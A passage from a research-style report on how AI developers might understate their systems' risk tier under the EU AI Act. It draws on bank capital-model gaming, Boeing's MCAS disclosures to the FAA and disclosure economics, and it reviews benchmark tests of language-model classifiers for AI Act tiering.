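| Average risk weight (a higher weight means more capital) | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate on the loans | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' default estimates that counted were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a downturn and a recovery. Those that didn't count were about right or slightly too high, so the banks evidently knew how to forecast defaults.

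The loans in the two columns went to different borrowers, which might explain some of the gap. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. A firm's probability of default doesn't depend on the terms of a particular loan, so the two banks should have reported similar estimates. The bank whose capital requirement was affected reported a probability 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's. For a typical firm, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

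Behn and colleagues also give a much larger figure. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more. But this figure covers all the error in the estimates, including any honest mistakes about the economy, so the comparison of the same firm at two banks is a better measure of the incentive's effect.

Banks understated risk most for firms that already looked safe, which is where lowering an estimate saves the most capital under the Basel formula. Banks that were short of capital reported lower probabilities of default than better-funded banks did for the same firm. The bias was also larger under the version of the rules that let banks do more of the calculation themselves.

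The extra error came from new lending and didn't require anyone to alter a file. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans from the year after the reform than on loans from the year before it. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the estimate for that borrower didn't fall noticeably, so an investigator comparing old and new versions of the same estimate would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong. Behn and colleagues stress that they aren't alleging outright fraud. They think the banks "optimized" their requirements within the discretion they had.

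The interest rates are harder to explain innocently, because the banks charged more, on average, for the loans they reported as safer. This suggests that somebody in the bank had a more realistic view of the risk. Subprime lenders' interest rates became less informative as the lenders sold more of their loans, but these German banks kept the risk and had to price it. Documents from another part of a business can be a good check on its regulatory filings if their writers would lose money by being wrong.

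Supervisors could easily have missed the problem, because the models used under the new rules were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low overall. An AI classifier could similarly rank systems in roughly the right order of risk and still place too many below the risk threshold, and testing only the order wouldn't reveal this.

The bias also seems to have been weaker for the few firms with an outside credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were more careful when a supervisor could compare their numbers with something else.

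### Pilot training for the 737 MAX

When a manufacturer brings out a new version of an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how much extra training pilots need, on a five-level scale from A to E. Level B generally means a few hours on a computer or tablet, and Level D time in a full-flight simulator. The level is effectively a risk tier, though the regulator assigns it. It depends on how far the new version differs from the old one, and the FAA learns much of this from the manufacturer.

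Boeing designed the 737 MAX to have a pilot training requirement no higher than Level B. Airlines that already flew the older 737 would save money on training, which would make the MAX more attractive than a competitor's plane. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose statement of facts Boeing accepted as true in January 2021, puts Boeing's saving from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million.

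The dispute was about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down by adjusting the horizontal part of the tail. As first designed, it could act only during a sharp turn at high speed, a manoeuvre that passenger flights don't normally make. Boeing staff described it this way to the FAA's training group in June 2015, and the description was accurate then.

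Boeing then extended the software to nearly the whole speed range of the plane, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who assess airworthiness but not the training group, which has different people and reporting lines. In August 2016 the training group provisionally chose Level B, on the understanding that the plane's systems wouldn't change significantly.

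So far, this resembles the case of the AI scribes, which gained functions after they had been described, except that Boeing's pilots noticed the change. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator on 15 November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

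A week later, Boeing returned the training group's draft report and proposed deleting the reference to MCAS, saying that it operated outside normal flight. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017. Neither message mentioned the wider speed range. The FAA published its report that July. It specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals and training materials for pilots at US airlines.

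The training group learned of the change only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157, and the United States grounded the plane three days later. MCAS had activated on both flights. The group had published its report without the full facts, so we can't know whether it would otherwise have required Level D training.

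Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot for the MAX. A jury acquitted him of all charges on 23 March 2022, according to a note on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The jurors took less than two hours to find him not guilty on four counts of wire fraud, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror saw the affair more as a communication failure by the company and the regulator, Flying reports.

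Boeing admitted that its pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the one pilot tried for fraud. Both outcomes can stand because Boeing's admission bound only Boeing. They show how hard it is to prove intent, even with the chat messages as evidence. The training group had the wrong description of MCAS regardless of what anyone intended.

The case against the company went on for another five years. Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing owed about $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines. The fine itself was $243.6 million, exactly the estimated saving. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* gives the later history:

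- In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run a proper programme against fraud.
- In December 2024 the judge rejected a proposed plea agreement.
- In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute.
- On 6 November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge.

Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Relatives of the victims appealed, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused to rehear the case in May 2026. Neither Boeing nor any of its employees has been convicted over MCAS.

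No statistical test would have caught this, because there was only one plane and one report. But the FAA as a whole already had the missing fact. Anyone who had compared the airworthiness group's account of MCAS with the training group's would have seen that they described different software.

### Looking for the same signs in AI filings

Researchers can count how many borrowers defaulted within a year, but they can't check AI risk tiers against outcomes in the same way. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, even if it never treats anyone unfairly, and an applicant it does treat unfairly will probably never find out. A serious accident may expose one bad description, as it did at Boeing, but an authority can't wait for enough accidents to estimate the miss rate, which is the share of truly high-risk systems placed in a lower tier.

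Colombia is the most useful precedent here, because no later event revealed that a family's score was wrong. Camacho and Conover instead used household surveys in which people had nothing to gain from their answers. For AI systems, the closest substitute is to give independent experts full access to a random sample of systems and have them assign each one a reference tier. This is slow and expensive, and the experts will sometimes disagree, as they did about health apps.

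**Bunching.** The AI Act's high-risk tier has no score with a cutoff, so there may be no distribution of scores to check. A classifier might produce one if it scores each description and flags everything above 50. A cluster of filings at 48 and 49 would then be a reason to look more closely, particularly if developers can test drafts before they file.

Copied wording is another form of bunching. One municipal office could leave a trace in 45,000 records, and a consultancy that writes filings for hundreds of clients might leave a similar one. But honest filings can also look alike, because lawyers reuse templates and the developer of an exempt CV database will naturally borrow the European Commission's description of one. Shared wording is therefore a reason to inspect some of the products and check whether they are as similar as their descriptions.

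**Errors in one direction.** Suppose reviewers re-examine a random sample of filings from every tier and change the tier of 30 of them. If upward and downward corrections were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would occur about once in a million times. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten, so it would be weak evidence that errors favor one direction. Behn and colleagues had tens of thousands of loans each year, but a national AI authority may have a few hundred filings.

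Even a very uneven split doesn't prove gaming, since honest omissions also tend to lower the tier. The German study dealt with this by comparing estimates that counted with estimates that didn't. A similar comparison may be possible for AI. A developer whose product is already high-risk because of one function gains less by playing down another. If such developers readily mention that their software scores people, while developers with an exemption to protect hardly ever do, carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The products would have to be similar in other respects, however, and enough similar products would be hard to find in a few hundred filings.

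A change in reported information when the rules change can be a sign of gaming. In Colombia, the clearest evidence was that the cliff appeared just after officials got the formula. For AI, an authority could compare how developers describe similar products before and after the high-risk duties start in December 2027, and before and after the Commission publishes its final guidelines.

Detecting gaming would require a baseline from before developers adapted, and it may already be late to collect one, since they can now read the Act and the draft guidelines. Old manuals and sales pages are probably the best record of how developers described their products when less depended on the description. The evidence from German banks also suggests looking at products introduced since the change, because edits to existing files may not reveal any gaming.

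A sudden shift in wording can also have an honest cause, because some developers will really have removed the scoring feature. In Colombia, household surveys showed that a real increase in poverty did not explain the cluster of families at 47. The text of an AI filing can't show whether the feature was really removed, so somebody has to look at the product.

Boeing's case suggests comparing a developer's descriptions of the same system to different readers, a check that works even for a single filing. The developer of an AI medical product may have to describe it to a notified body as well as to an AI regulator, and a hiring tool may also appear in a data protection assessment. The developer may want to stress different things to each reader. An authority that can obtain both documents should look for functions that appear in only one, and check the dates, since an older description may have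 been true when it was written.

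## What to ask developers and how to treat missing answers

Comparing a developer's documents is slow, and there is less of it to do if the submission form requires the developer to state the important facts. An open request, such as "Describe the system and its purpose", lets the developer choose which facts to include. The hypothetical hiring tool could then pass review with a true sentence about organising applications.

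The alternative is a short list of specific questions about what the product does. For the hiring tool, it might look like this:

| Question to the developer | True answer | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What does the tool produce about each applicant? | A suitability score | A score about an individual goes beyond preparatory work |
| What determines the order in which the recruiter sees applicants? | The score | A tool that only files documents has no need to rank people |
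| Who acts on the output, and what have they already decided by then? | A recruiter, who has decided nothing yet | The tool can't be improving finished work |
| Can an applicant lose out although nobody opened the application? | Yes, if the recruiter stops partway down the list | The tool influences the outcome even though a person formally decides |
| What other software receives the output? | None | Two modules that look harmless alone may influence a decision together |

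### Facts and statements of purpose

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) distinguishes claims that can be proved wrong from claims that can't. A scale can disprove a diamond seller's stated weight, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't be disproved, mainly because nobody knows what "best" means.

A developer can truthfully say that a tool "organises applications" whether it is a searchable database, lists applications in order of arrival, or ranks them by predicted performance. "The tool lists applicants by date of arrival" is true only of the second. If the tool ranks people by score, anyone with a test account can find out that this statement is false. A developer who wants the lower tier would then have to lie, and many people who would happily write "organises" won't do that.

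The same kind of question might have helped with the 737 MAX. If the FAA's training group had required a written answer to "At what speeds can MCAS move the tail?", Boeing's pilots would have had to disclose the wider range or give a number they knew was wrong.

Factual questions don't prevent fraud, though. Colombia's poverty questionnaire was full of them, and officials still falsified answers, many of which a second visit to the house could have exposed. Developers can also learn from the questions which facts count. Such disclosure was a problem in Colombia, where the formula had been obscure, but it matters less for the AI Act because anyone can read the criteria.

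Questions about human review need to be specific, because a developer can answer yes to "Is there a human in the loop?" without showing what the human does. The type of involvement matters because it may help to show that one of the exemption's conditions applies, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains. More useful questions cover when the human steps in and how much the system influences the decision. Mondaq's *The EU's New High-Risk AI Rulebook* says regulators can be expected to look at a system's practical influence as well as its formal governance. For the hiring tool, an examiner could ask what share of applications recruiters open. If they open only the top 40 of 400, the tool has in effect rejected the other 360.

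Free prose still has a place, because the law depends on intended purpose, which somebody has to state, and because a product may do something that no question anticipated. But the prose should come after the factual answers, and an examiner shouldn't lower a tier based on the prose alone.

### A trial with 78 practitioners

Honest people also have trouble with these forms. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025, *Self-Service or Not?*) built a web tool that guides users through the AI Act's classification rules one question at a time. All three work at Siemens, and two also work at the Technical University of Munich. They tested the tool in two phases with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff.

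In the first phase, 11 people each classified one of their own real projects while sharing their screens with at least two members of the research team. The projects included software that monitors train cameras for brawls and a tool that highlights clauses in legal documents. In the second phase, 67 people used an improved version alone, while the software recorded how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they clicked.

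The observed group had trouble with the law's vocabulary, starting with whether their product was an "AI system" at all. "Safety component" was worse, because the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules define it differently, and an engineer who knows one definition may apply it to the other law without noticing. On the question about banned practices, several people thought about how somebody might misuse their product instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. (That mistake presumably puts a product in too high a tier, a reminder that confusion doesn't always favour the developer.)

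Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether EU product law covers the system and requires a third-party assessment. To answer it, a developer has to know the scope and procedures of about 20 laws, which is too much to expect of a project manager. An examiner could instead ask what the product is, what it is built into and who certifies it, then work out the legal answer.

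Definitions and worked examples were the most popular kinds of help. Only six of the 67 participants clicked for an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert to contact very highly. People were more confident when they had a clear idea of their system's purpose, functions and users. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore recommend asking for inputs, outputs, intended users and human oversight, even where the answers aren't used directly to set the tier.

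The study did not measure how often people arrived at the correct tier. Schnitzer and colleagues mention several misclassifications, but most of their numbers concern clicks and confidence. They note that people who were unsure about a question might carry on with a possibly wrong answer. Confident users may be wrong too, so the 46 people who reported no difficulty weren't necessarily more accurate than the 21 who reported some. Participants in a research trial also had little obvious reason to slant their answers, so we can learn about confusion from this study but almost nothing about gaming.

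The tool would be easy to game where it lists the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption and has the user tick those that apply. The developer of a ranking tool can tick "narrow procedural task" and continue. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) sets out the Act's classification as a diagram of yes-or-no decisions. That is a sensible order for an examiner to reason in, but many of the decisions are legal conclusions, and a developer who makes them is classifying its own system.

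### Why silence can be bad news

Some developers will leave questions blank, whatever they are asked. Grossman used the example of boxes of apples to work out how a sensible reader should treat a missing answer.

Suppose a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller can write a number on the box, write "at least" some number, or write nothing, but can't lie, because the buyer will count the apples later and can hold the seller to the label. What should the buyer conclude if the box has no label?

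1. Suppose buyers assume that an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. Every seller with more than 50 then has a reason to label the box.
2. Now only boxes with 50 or fewer are unlabelled. If all numbers were equally common to begin with, these average 25, and buyers who notice this pay for 25.
3. Sellers with more than 25 now start to label their boxes too, and the average falls again.
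4. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label, and buyers are right to assume that a blank means zero.

Economists call this unravelling, and it also applies to vague labels. A sensible buyer assumes the worst that is consistent with the label. They take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

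In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for anyone who tries to persuade a decision-maker, and named a regulated firm facing a regulator as an example. In his proof, a seller who can prove everything about a product never has to accept less than it is worth. Buyers who understand sellers' motives aren't fooled on average, so sellers on average get what their products are worth. Since no seller gets less than that, none can get more, and sellers gain nothing by hiding facts.

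An apple seller can get a higher price for every extra apple that buyers know about, but a developer gains from disclosure only if it puts the system in a lower tier. Suppose that 80 of 100 hiring tools qualify for the lower tier, and the examiner puts every silent filing in whichever tier is more likely. All 100 developers can then stay silent and get the lower tier. The 80 whose tools qualify gain nothing by revealing their facts, so silence never becomes a sign of bad facts, and the other 20 benefit. To prevent this, the examiner has to announce in advance that silence means the higher tier.

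A written rule also helps because people aren't naturally suspicious enough of missing answers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment using a simple version of this game. The informed players revealed good information and withheld bad information, as the theory predicts, but many of the other players assumed the withheld information was better than it was unless they got repeated feedback. Examiners of AI systems rarely get such feedback, since they seldom learn what a silent developer was hiding.

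### Where the argument fails for AI systems

The argument depends on claims that someone can verify. An examiner with access to the product can check what appears on a recruiter's screen. Whether recruiters exercise independent judgement is harder to check, so a missing answer to that question deserves less weight.

The reader must also know that the developer has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), which summarises this literature, traces the problem to a 1985 paper by Dye. If the sender may not know the answer, the reader can't tell whether silence means withholding or ignorance. Such ignorance is common with AI. A company that builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model knows that the tool gives scores, but may not know whether the model infers age from graduation dates and marks older applicants down.

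Nobody outside the company knows how much evidence exists. A developer who submits three good bias tests may have run three or thirty. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of the idea that reports can be checked. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and senders can't prove that they have no more. The examiner can partly avoid this problem by naming the test ("the scores for these 200 CVs, with and without graduation dates"), so that there is only one result to report and its absence is easy to notice.

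For facts that a developer might not know, the form should offer "We have not measured this" as an answer, because it is more useful to the examiner than a guess. That answer shouldn't earn the lower tier, or developers will have a reason not to measure, but it can come with a deadline for finding out.

Readers also have limited attention. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, and the seller reports the most favourable ones. A developer writing a two-page prose summary can select facts in much the same way. Language models can read far longer filings, but people can still check only a few facts against the product, and it is better if the examiner picks them.

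### The default for the hiring tool

If a question about a system is unanswered, the system gets the higher tier by default until there is evidence for a lower one. This reverses the usual assumption that a feature nobody mentioned doesn't exist.

Suppose the developer leaves blank the question about the order of applicants. The examiner provisionally treats the tool as high-risk and tells the developer which answer is missing and what would settle it, such as a screen recording and the settings file. What the developer should do next depends on the product:

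| What the tool does | Blank | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists applicants by date | Higher tier | Lower tier, if the other answers allow it | Higher tier |
| Ranks applicants by score | Higher tier | Higher tier | Lower tier, until somebody checks |

The developer of the date-ordered list has good reason to reply, while the developer of the ranking tool gains nothing by staying silent and can get the lower tier only by lying. The rule therefore removes the reward for omission but makes lying relatively more attractive, so it should be combined with some checks of the product itself.

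Examiners should treat evasive answers as blanks. If the developer writes that the order depends on "date, keywords or suitability, according to customer settings", the examiner should follow Grossman and assume suitability, the worst reading the words allow. If a language model reads the form, its designers should likewise have it record "not stated" where a fact is missing, because a model that fills the gap with a plausible guess will usually base it on the developer's wording.

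The European Commission already applies a similar default to products marketed for any task, and in its draft guidelines it expects developers to describe a system's functions with "no ambiguity" about its scope. But the AI Act has no general rule that a blank answer makes a system high-risk, so an EU authority would probably have to treat such a rating as a reason to investigate, not as a final classification. A public buyer or a company's own compliance department is freer to adopt the default.

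The default should cover only the few questions that decide the tier. Suppose an honest developer has a 2% chance of overlooking any one question. About 18% of honest filings will then have at least one accidental blank if there are 10 questions, and about 55% will if there are 40. An online form that requires a reason for every blank would prevent most accidental ones.

### The cost to small firms

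Small firms have the best case against assigning the higher tier by default. A company with eight employees and no lawyer may get that tier because it didn't understand a question, while a large competitor with a riskier product has a department to fill in the form. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that their participants, who worked without the company's other experts, were in a similar position to staff at small firms. If so, roughly a third of small developers might struggle even with a purpose-built tool, though the participants worked for a huge industrial company and had probably had more contact with product regulation than most.

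Disclosure costs also make silence weaker evidence that a firm is hiding something. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full unravelling is possible only if *x* − *c* is never below zero, where *x* is what a firm's information is worth once revealed, measured from the worst case, and *c* is the cost of revealing it. A small cost therefore doesn't prevent full unravelling by itself. But if proving a good fact would cost some firms more than they would gain from it, they will stay silent alongside the firms with something to hide.

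Mills reports an estimated compliance cost in the tens of thousands of euros per high-risk system, which gives a rough idea of how expensive evidence can get before honest developers stop supplying it. If a screen recording and a day of an engineer's time cost €1,000, nearly every developer whose facts support a lower tier will supply them. If the examiner demands an outside test for €30,000, some honest developers will accept the higher tier instead, and others may drop the product.

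The evidence for a lower tier should therefore be easy to produce, at least at first. Examiners can accept screenshots and sample outputs, reserve expensive tests for cases where this evidence is contradictory, and ask for facts in ordinary language so that nobody needs a lawyer to reply. They should also give developers a few weeks to fill a gap before the provisional tier has any consequences, and answer promptly, since a small firm may lose a sale while it waits. The default seems justified only with these protections, because otherwise a developer's tier would depend mostly on the size of its legal department.

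### Changes that should trigger a new submission

A correct answer can go out of date, as it did with the AI scribes and MCAS. "Tell us about any significant change" is a poor instruction because it lets the developer decide what is significant. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date become subject to the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a developer may prefer to call a redesign an update.

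A list of specific events leaves less room for this. For the hiring tool, it would include:

- **A new user group.** The developer starts selling to job centres, which may use the scores to decide who gets help.
- **A new feature or output.** The tool begins to suggest interview questions or explain why a candidate is weak.
- **A new underlying model.** The developer replaces the language model that compares CVs with job advertisements. The feature list stays the same, but the scores may not.
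- **A change in human review.** Recruiters used to see every application and now see only the top 50.
- **A new setting or default.** Customers can turn on a ranking that used to be unavailable.
- **A new connection.** Another program starts to act on the scores, so the two may now count as one system. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, points out that this can happen with AI agents too.
- **New sales claims.** A brochure promises to "find your best candidates", whatever the filing says.

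Sometimes someone other than the original developer should make the new submission, such as a customer that repurposes a product for hiring. Under the Commission's draft, the same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original developer may never hear about the change, so a form for customers who adapt AI products needs the same questions.

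Model changes are the hardest to handle, because a developer may switch models several times a year and a full submission each time would be excessive. A short confirmation should usually be enough. The developer answers the tier-deciding questions again and runs a fixed set of CVs through the old and new versions. If an answer changes, or the new version produces a kind of output the old one didn't, the developer makes a full submission. Developers should also repeat the confirmation once a year even if they report no changes, since added features can gradually change what the product does without anyone noticing.

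## How AI assigns a tier and how often it is right

A classifier can read a completed form and propose a tier in seconds. In the most direct test so far, one recognised 88% of high-risk systems, but it worked from descriptions that another language model had written without concealing anything.

### From form to tier

A complete classifier goes through five steps. For the hypothetical hiring tool, they would look like this:

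1. Extract the facts. A language model reads the form, the manual and the brochures and fills in a fixed list: the tool scores each applicant, the score sets the order on the screen, and the recruiter decides afterwards.
2. Retrieve the law. Search software finds the passages that bear on those facts, here the employment entry in Annex III, Article 6(3) and the definition of profiling.
3. Apply the rules. Recruitment is a listed use, and a suitability score rules out the exemptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.
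4. Propose a tier with reasons. Each reason should cite a fact and a provision, so that an examiner can see which one to dispute.
5. Refer doubtful cases to a person.

The third step takes judgement because many of the AI Act's criteria are abstract and need further evaluation in each case, as Gasiola and colleagues point out. The fifth step needs a rule for referral that is fixed in advance. Sensible grounds for referral include a missing answer to a question that decides the tier, documents that contradict each other, and two runs of the classifier that produce different tiers.

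*TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, December 2025) describes a working tool built at a Greek research centre. The user ticks boxes about prohibited and high-risk practices, then describes the AI system's domain, type, input data and intended use in free text. The tool stores each article of the AI Act as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It picks the articles closest in meaning to the description and passes them to a mid-sized language model from the French company Mistral, which returns a tier and a list of relevant articles.

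The tool got the tier right in all four scenarios its designers tried, which is too few to say much about its accuracy. Its lists of relevant articles for the two high-risk scenarios both omitted Article 6, which contains the classification rules. The list for a video game character, correctly rated low-risk, began with the articles on transparency, human oversight and risk management for high-risk systems. The tool can evidently assign the correct tier but cite articles that don't support it, so an examiner should check the citations separately.

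In an official process, users would classify their own systems through the tick boxes before the language model did, because they reach the model only after ticking answers that rule out prohibited and high-risk practices.

### Three designs

The oldest design is a text classifier that learns which words tend to go with which tier from descriptions people have already sorted. *How Risky is my AI System?* (Weinzierl, Zilker et al., 2024) reports promising performance for a classifier built for the AI Act, with a display that highlights the words behind each prediction. Users found the highlighting helpful. It could show an examiner that the word "rank" had pushed a hiring tool into the high-risk tier, but a developer could see this too and avoid the word. Such a classifier also relies on these examples, not the text of the law, so somebody has to relabel them and retrain it when the guidelines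 change.

A language model with retrieval, like the TAI Scan Tool, is easier to update because new guidelines can go into the collection it searches, but nothing forces it to check every condition before it answers.

The third design does force it. Lawyers write a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, a language model answers each question from the description, and ordinary code combines the answers. (The web tool that Schnitzer and colleagues tested is a similar scheme with people answering.) Leaving aside the product safety route, the tree for the hiring tool would compute:

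high-risk = listed use AND (profiling OR NOT (a OR b OR c OR d))

Here a to d are the four conditions of Article 6(3).

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) compared such a tree with free prompting on a different legal question, whether a social media post is criminal incitement to hatred under German law. Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method. A legal researcher needed seven or eight hours to build and refine the tree. Under free prompting, the same models received the statute, the definitions and the order of steps, but wrote out their own reasoning and verdict. The test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed.

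Precision and recall both matter here and in the tests below. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. Recall is the share of items deserving a flag that got one, so a recall of 88% means 12% of those items were missed.

| Language model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Free prompting: precision | Free prompting: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
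| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The tree removed most of the false alarms. With Mistral Large it also found most of the illegal posts, but with GPT-5 mini the same tree missed 86% of them. An agency that switches to a cheaper model therefore has to retest its classifier from the start.

Trees are brittle because a single wrong answer can decide the outcome. In the German tree, a wrong "no" on any required element clears the post. In the AI Act tree, a wrong "yes" on any of the four exemption conditions exempts a high-risk tool that doesn't profile anyone. If the model makes that mistake 5% of the time on each condition, and the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly exempt 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of such tools. In practice the total would probably be lower because the mistakes would overlap.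 For example, "organises applications" could mislead a model about conditions (a) and (d) together.

Von Cossel suggests using free prompting as a first screen, because it misses so little, and the tree as a second stage before expert review. This is attractive for risk tiering, where missing a high-risk system is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But I doubt that the near-perfect recall would carry over. Von Cossel attributes the over-flagging to models confusing offensive speech with illegal speech, and a description of recruitment software contains nothing offensive. The second stage also can only remove flags, so a high-risk system that the tree wrongly clears never reaches the expert.

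### When the rules are wrong

*T-Norm Operators for EU AI Act Compliance Classification* (Laabs, 2026) tested only the step of applying the rules. Laabs, who works at a company that develops compliance software, wrote 14 rules for the AI Act, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Each of 1,035 system descriptions came with a score between 0 and 1 for how certain it was that each condition held. The software combined the scores for each rule and applied the rule if the result exceeded 0.5.

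There are several ways to combine scores. One case, a traffic management system with an emergency override, scored 0.93 for critical infrastructure, 0.88 for being a safety component and 0.61 for deciding autonomously. Its reference tier was high-risk.

| How the software combines the scores | Result for the traffic system | Accuracy on all cases | Tier too low | Tier too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
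| Adds them and subtracts 2 | 0.42 | 78.5% | 223 | 0 |
| Multiplies them | 0.499 | 81.2% | 195 | 0 |
| Takes the lowest | 0.61 | 84.5% | 152 | 8 |

Nearly all the errors put systems in too low a tier. Laabs notes that this follows from the design, because one doubtful condition is enough to make the whole score low. The multiplied score for the traffic system was about a thousandth below the threshold, and clearing a system on so small a margin without asking a person makes little sense.

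Laabs found that most of the misses involved systems that advise a human decision-maker, though the counts given for this finding fit an earlier 73-case round better than the full set. The hiring rule, for example, requires an "automated decision", although under the European Commission's draft guidelines a recruiter's final say doesn't lower a ranking tool's tier. The hypothetical hiring tool might score 0.95 for employment, 0.95 for recruitment and 0.3 for automated decision, and all three methods would clear it. A better language model wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the rule. Lawyers should therefore run the Commission's own examples through a tree before anyone relies on it.

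Laabs assigned the reference tiers without independent legal review. Laabs also supplied the condition scores with the cases, so the results do not measure how well software can extract those scores from a developer's prose.

### A direct test of tier assignment

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test by the Greek team that built the TAI Scan Tool. A language model wrote 339 short scenarios, each giving a system's domain, type, input data and intended use. A second model, Mistral Small 3.2 with retrieval, then assigned each one a tier.

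| Tier | Scenarios | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Transparency-only | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

These figures imply that the classifier recognised about 76 of the 86 high-risk systems. It may have placed some of the other ten in the prohibited tier, so the miss rate is at most 12%. The classifier also labelled about 17 of the 253 systems that were not high-risk as high-risk, a false alarm rate of about 7%.

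The classifier identified only 29% of the minimal-risk systems and evidently moved many of the others up to the transparency tier. The test may be partly at fault. Davvetas and colleagues based the transparency tier partly on Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They also prompted the model to consider privacy, civil liberties and potential misuse, and thinking about misuse had led several of Schnitzer's human participants to choose the wrong tier.

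The 88% is only as reliable as the reference tiers, which no lawyer assigned. The researchers drew up flowcharts from the Act, wrote a prompt for each tier, and treated the tier requested in the prompt as the correct answer. Some scenarios are debatable. For example, the researchers concede that a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote could be either high-risk or prohibited. They describe the classification run as a showcase and call for legal experts to validate the data.

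The sample also has only 86 high-risk cases, so the true recall for scenarios of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 94%.

### Knowing the law and judging compliance

Two other tests used stronger models and better human references, but neither asked for a tier.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a challenge held by the consultancy regenold, in which five specialised assistants and three general-purpose baselines were given 110 questions about the AI Act. Two of the baselines used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Experts wrote or edited the questions and listed the points that a correct answer must contain. Another language model marked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 judgements they checked.

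Only two of the specialised assistants beat all three baselines overall. The overall score counts brevity, citations, tone and speed as well as legal accuracy, and those two led mostly because their answers were shorter and their citations tidier. In the single-question version of the test, they got every required point right on 89% and 90% of questions. GPT-5.5 with five retrieved excerpts from the Act did so on 89%, and the weakest assistant on 63%. So an agency that wants legal accuracy may not need a specialised product, and a bad one could leave it worse off. The weak assistants would be hard to spot by reading their answers, because 99% of the judgements on professional tone were passes.

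The two questions the assistants failed most often both concern Article 6(3). One asks whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The experts wanted a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgements were fails, typically because the assistant had answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues admit that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer because of the rule on profiling. The organisers' own script for the multi-turn version of the test includes that rule. Tuning a classifier to such a reference answer will teach it to omit an important caveat.

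The questions cover the law as of 1 May 2026, before the summer's amendments and the Commission's draft guidelines. Only five of about 50 invited entrants took part, so they may not be typical of what is on sale.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge if an AI system meets a given requirement for high-risk systems, such as human oversight or record keeping. Every system in the test is already high-risk, so a model that did well might still be poor at assigning tiers.

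A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, covering uses such as exam proctoring, job hiring and credit scoring. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably non-compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Ten language models then rated the excerpts on the same scale.

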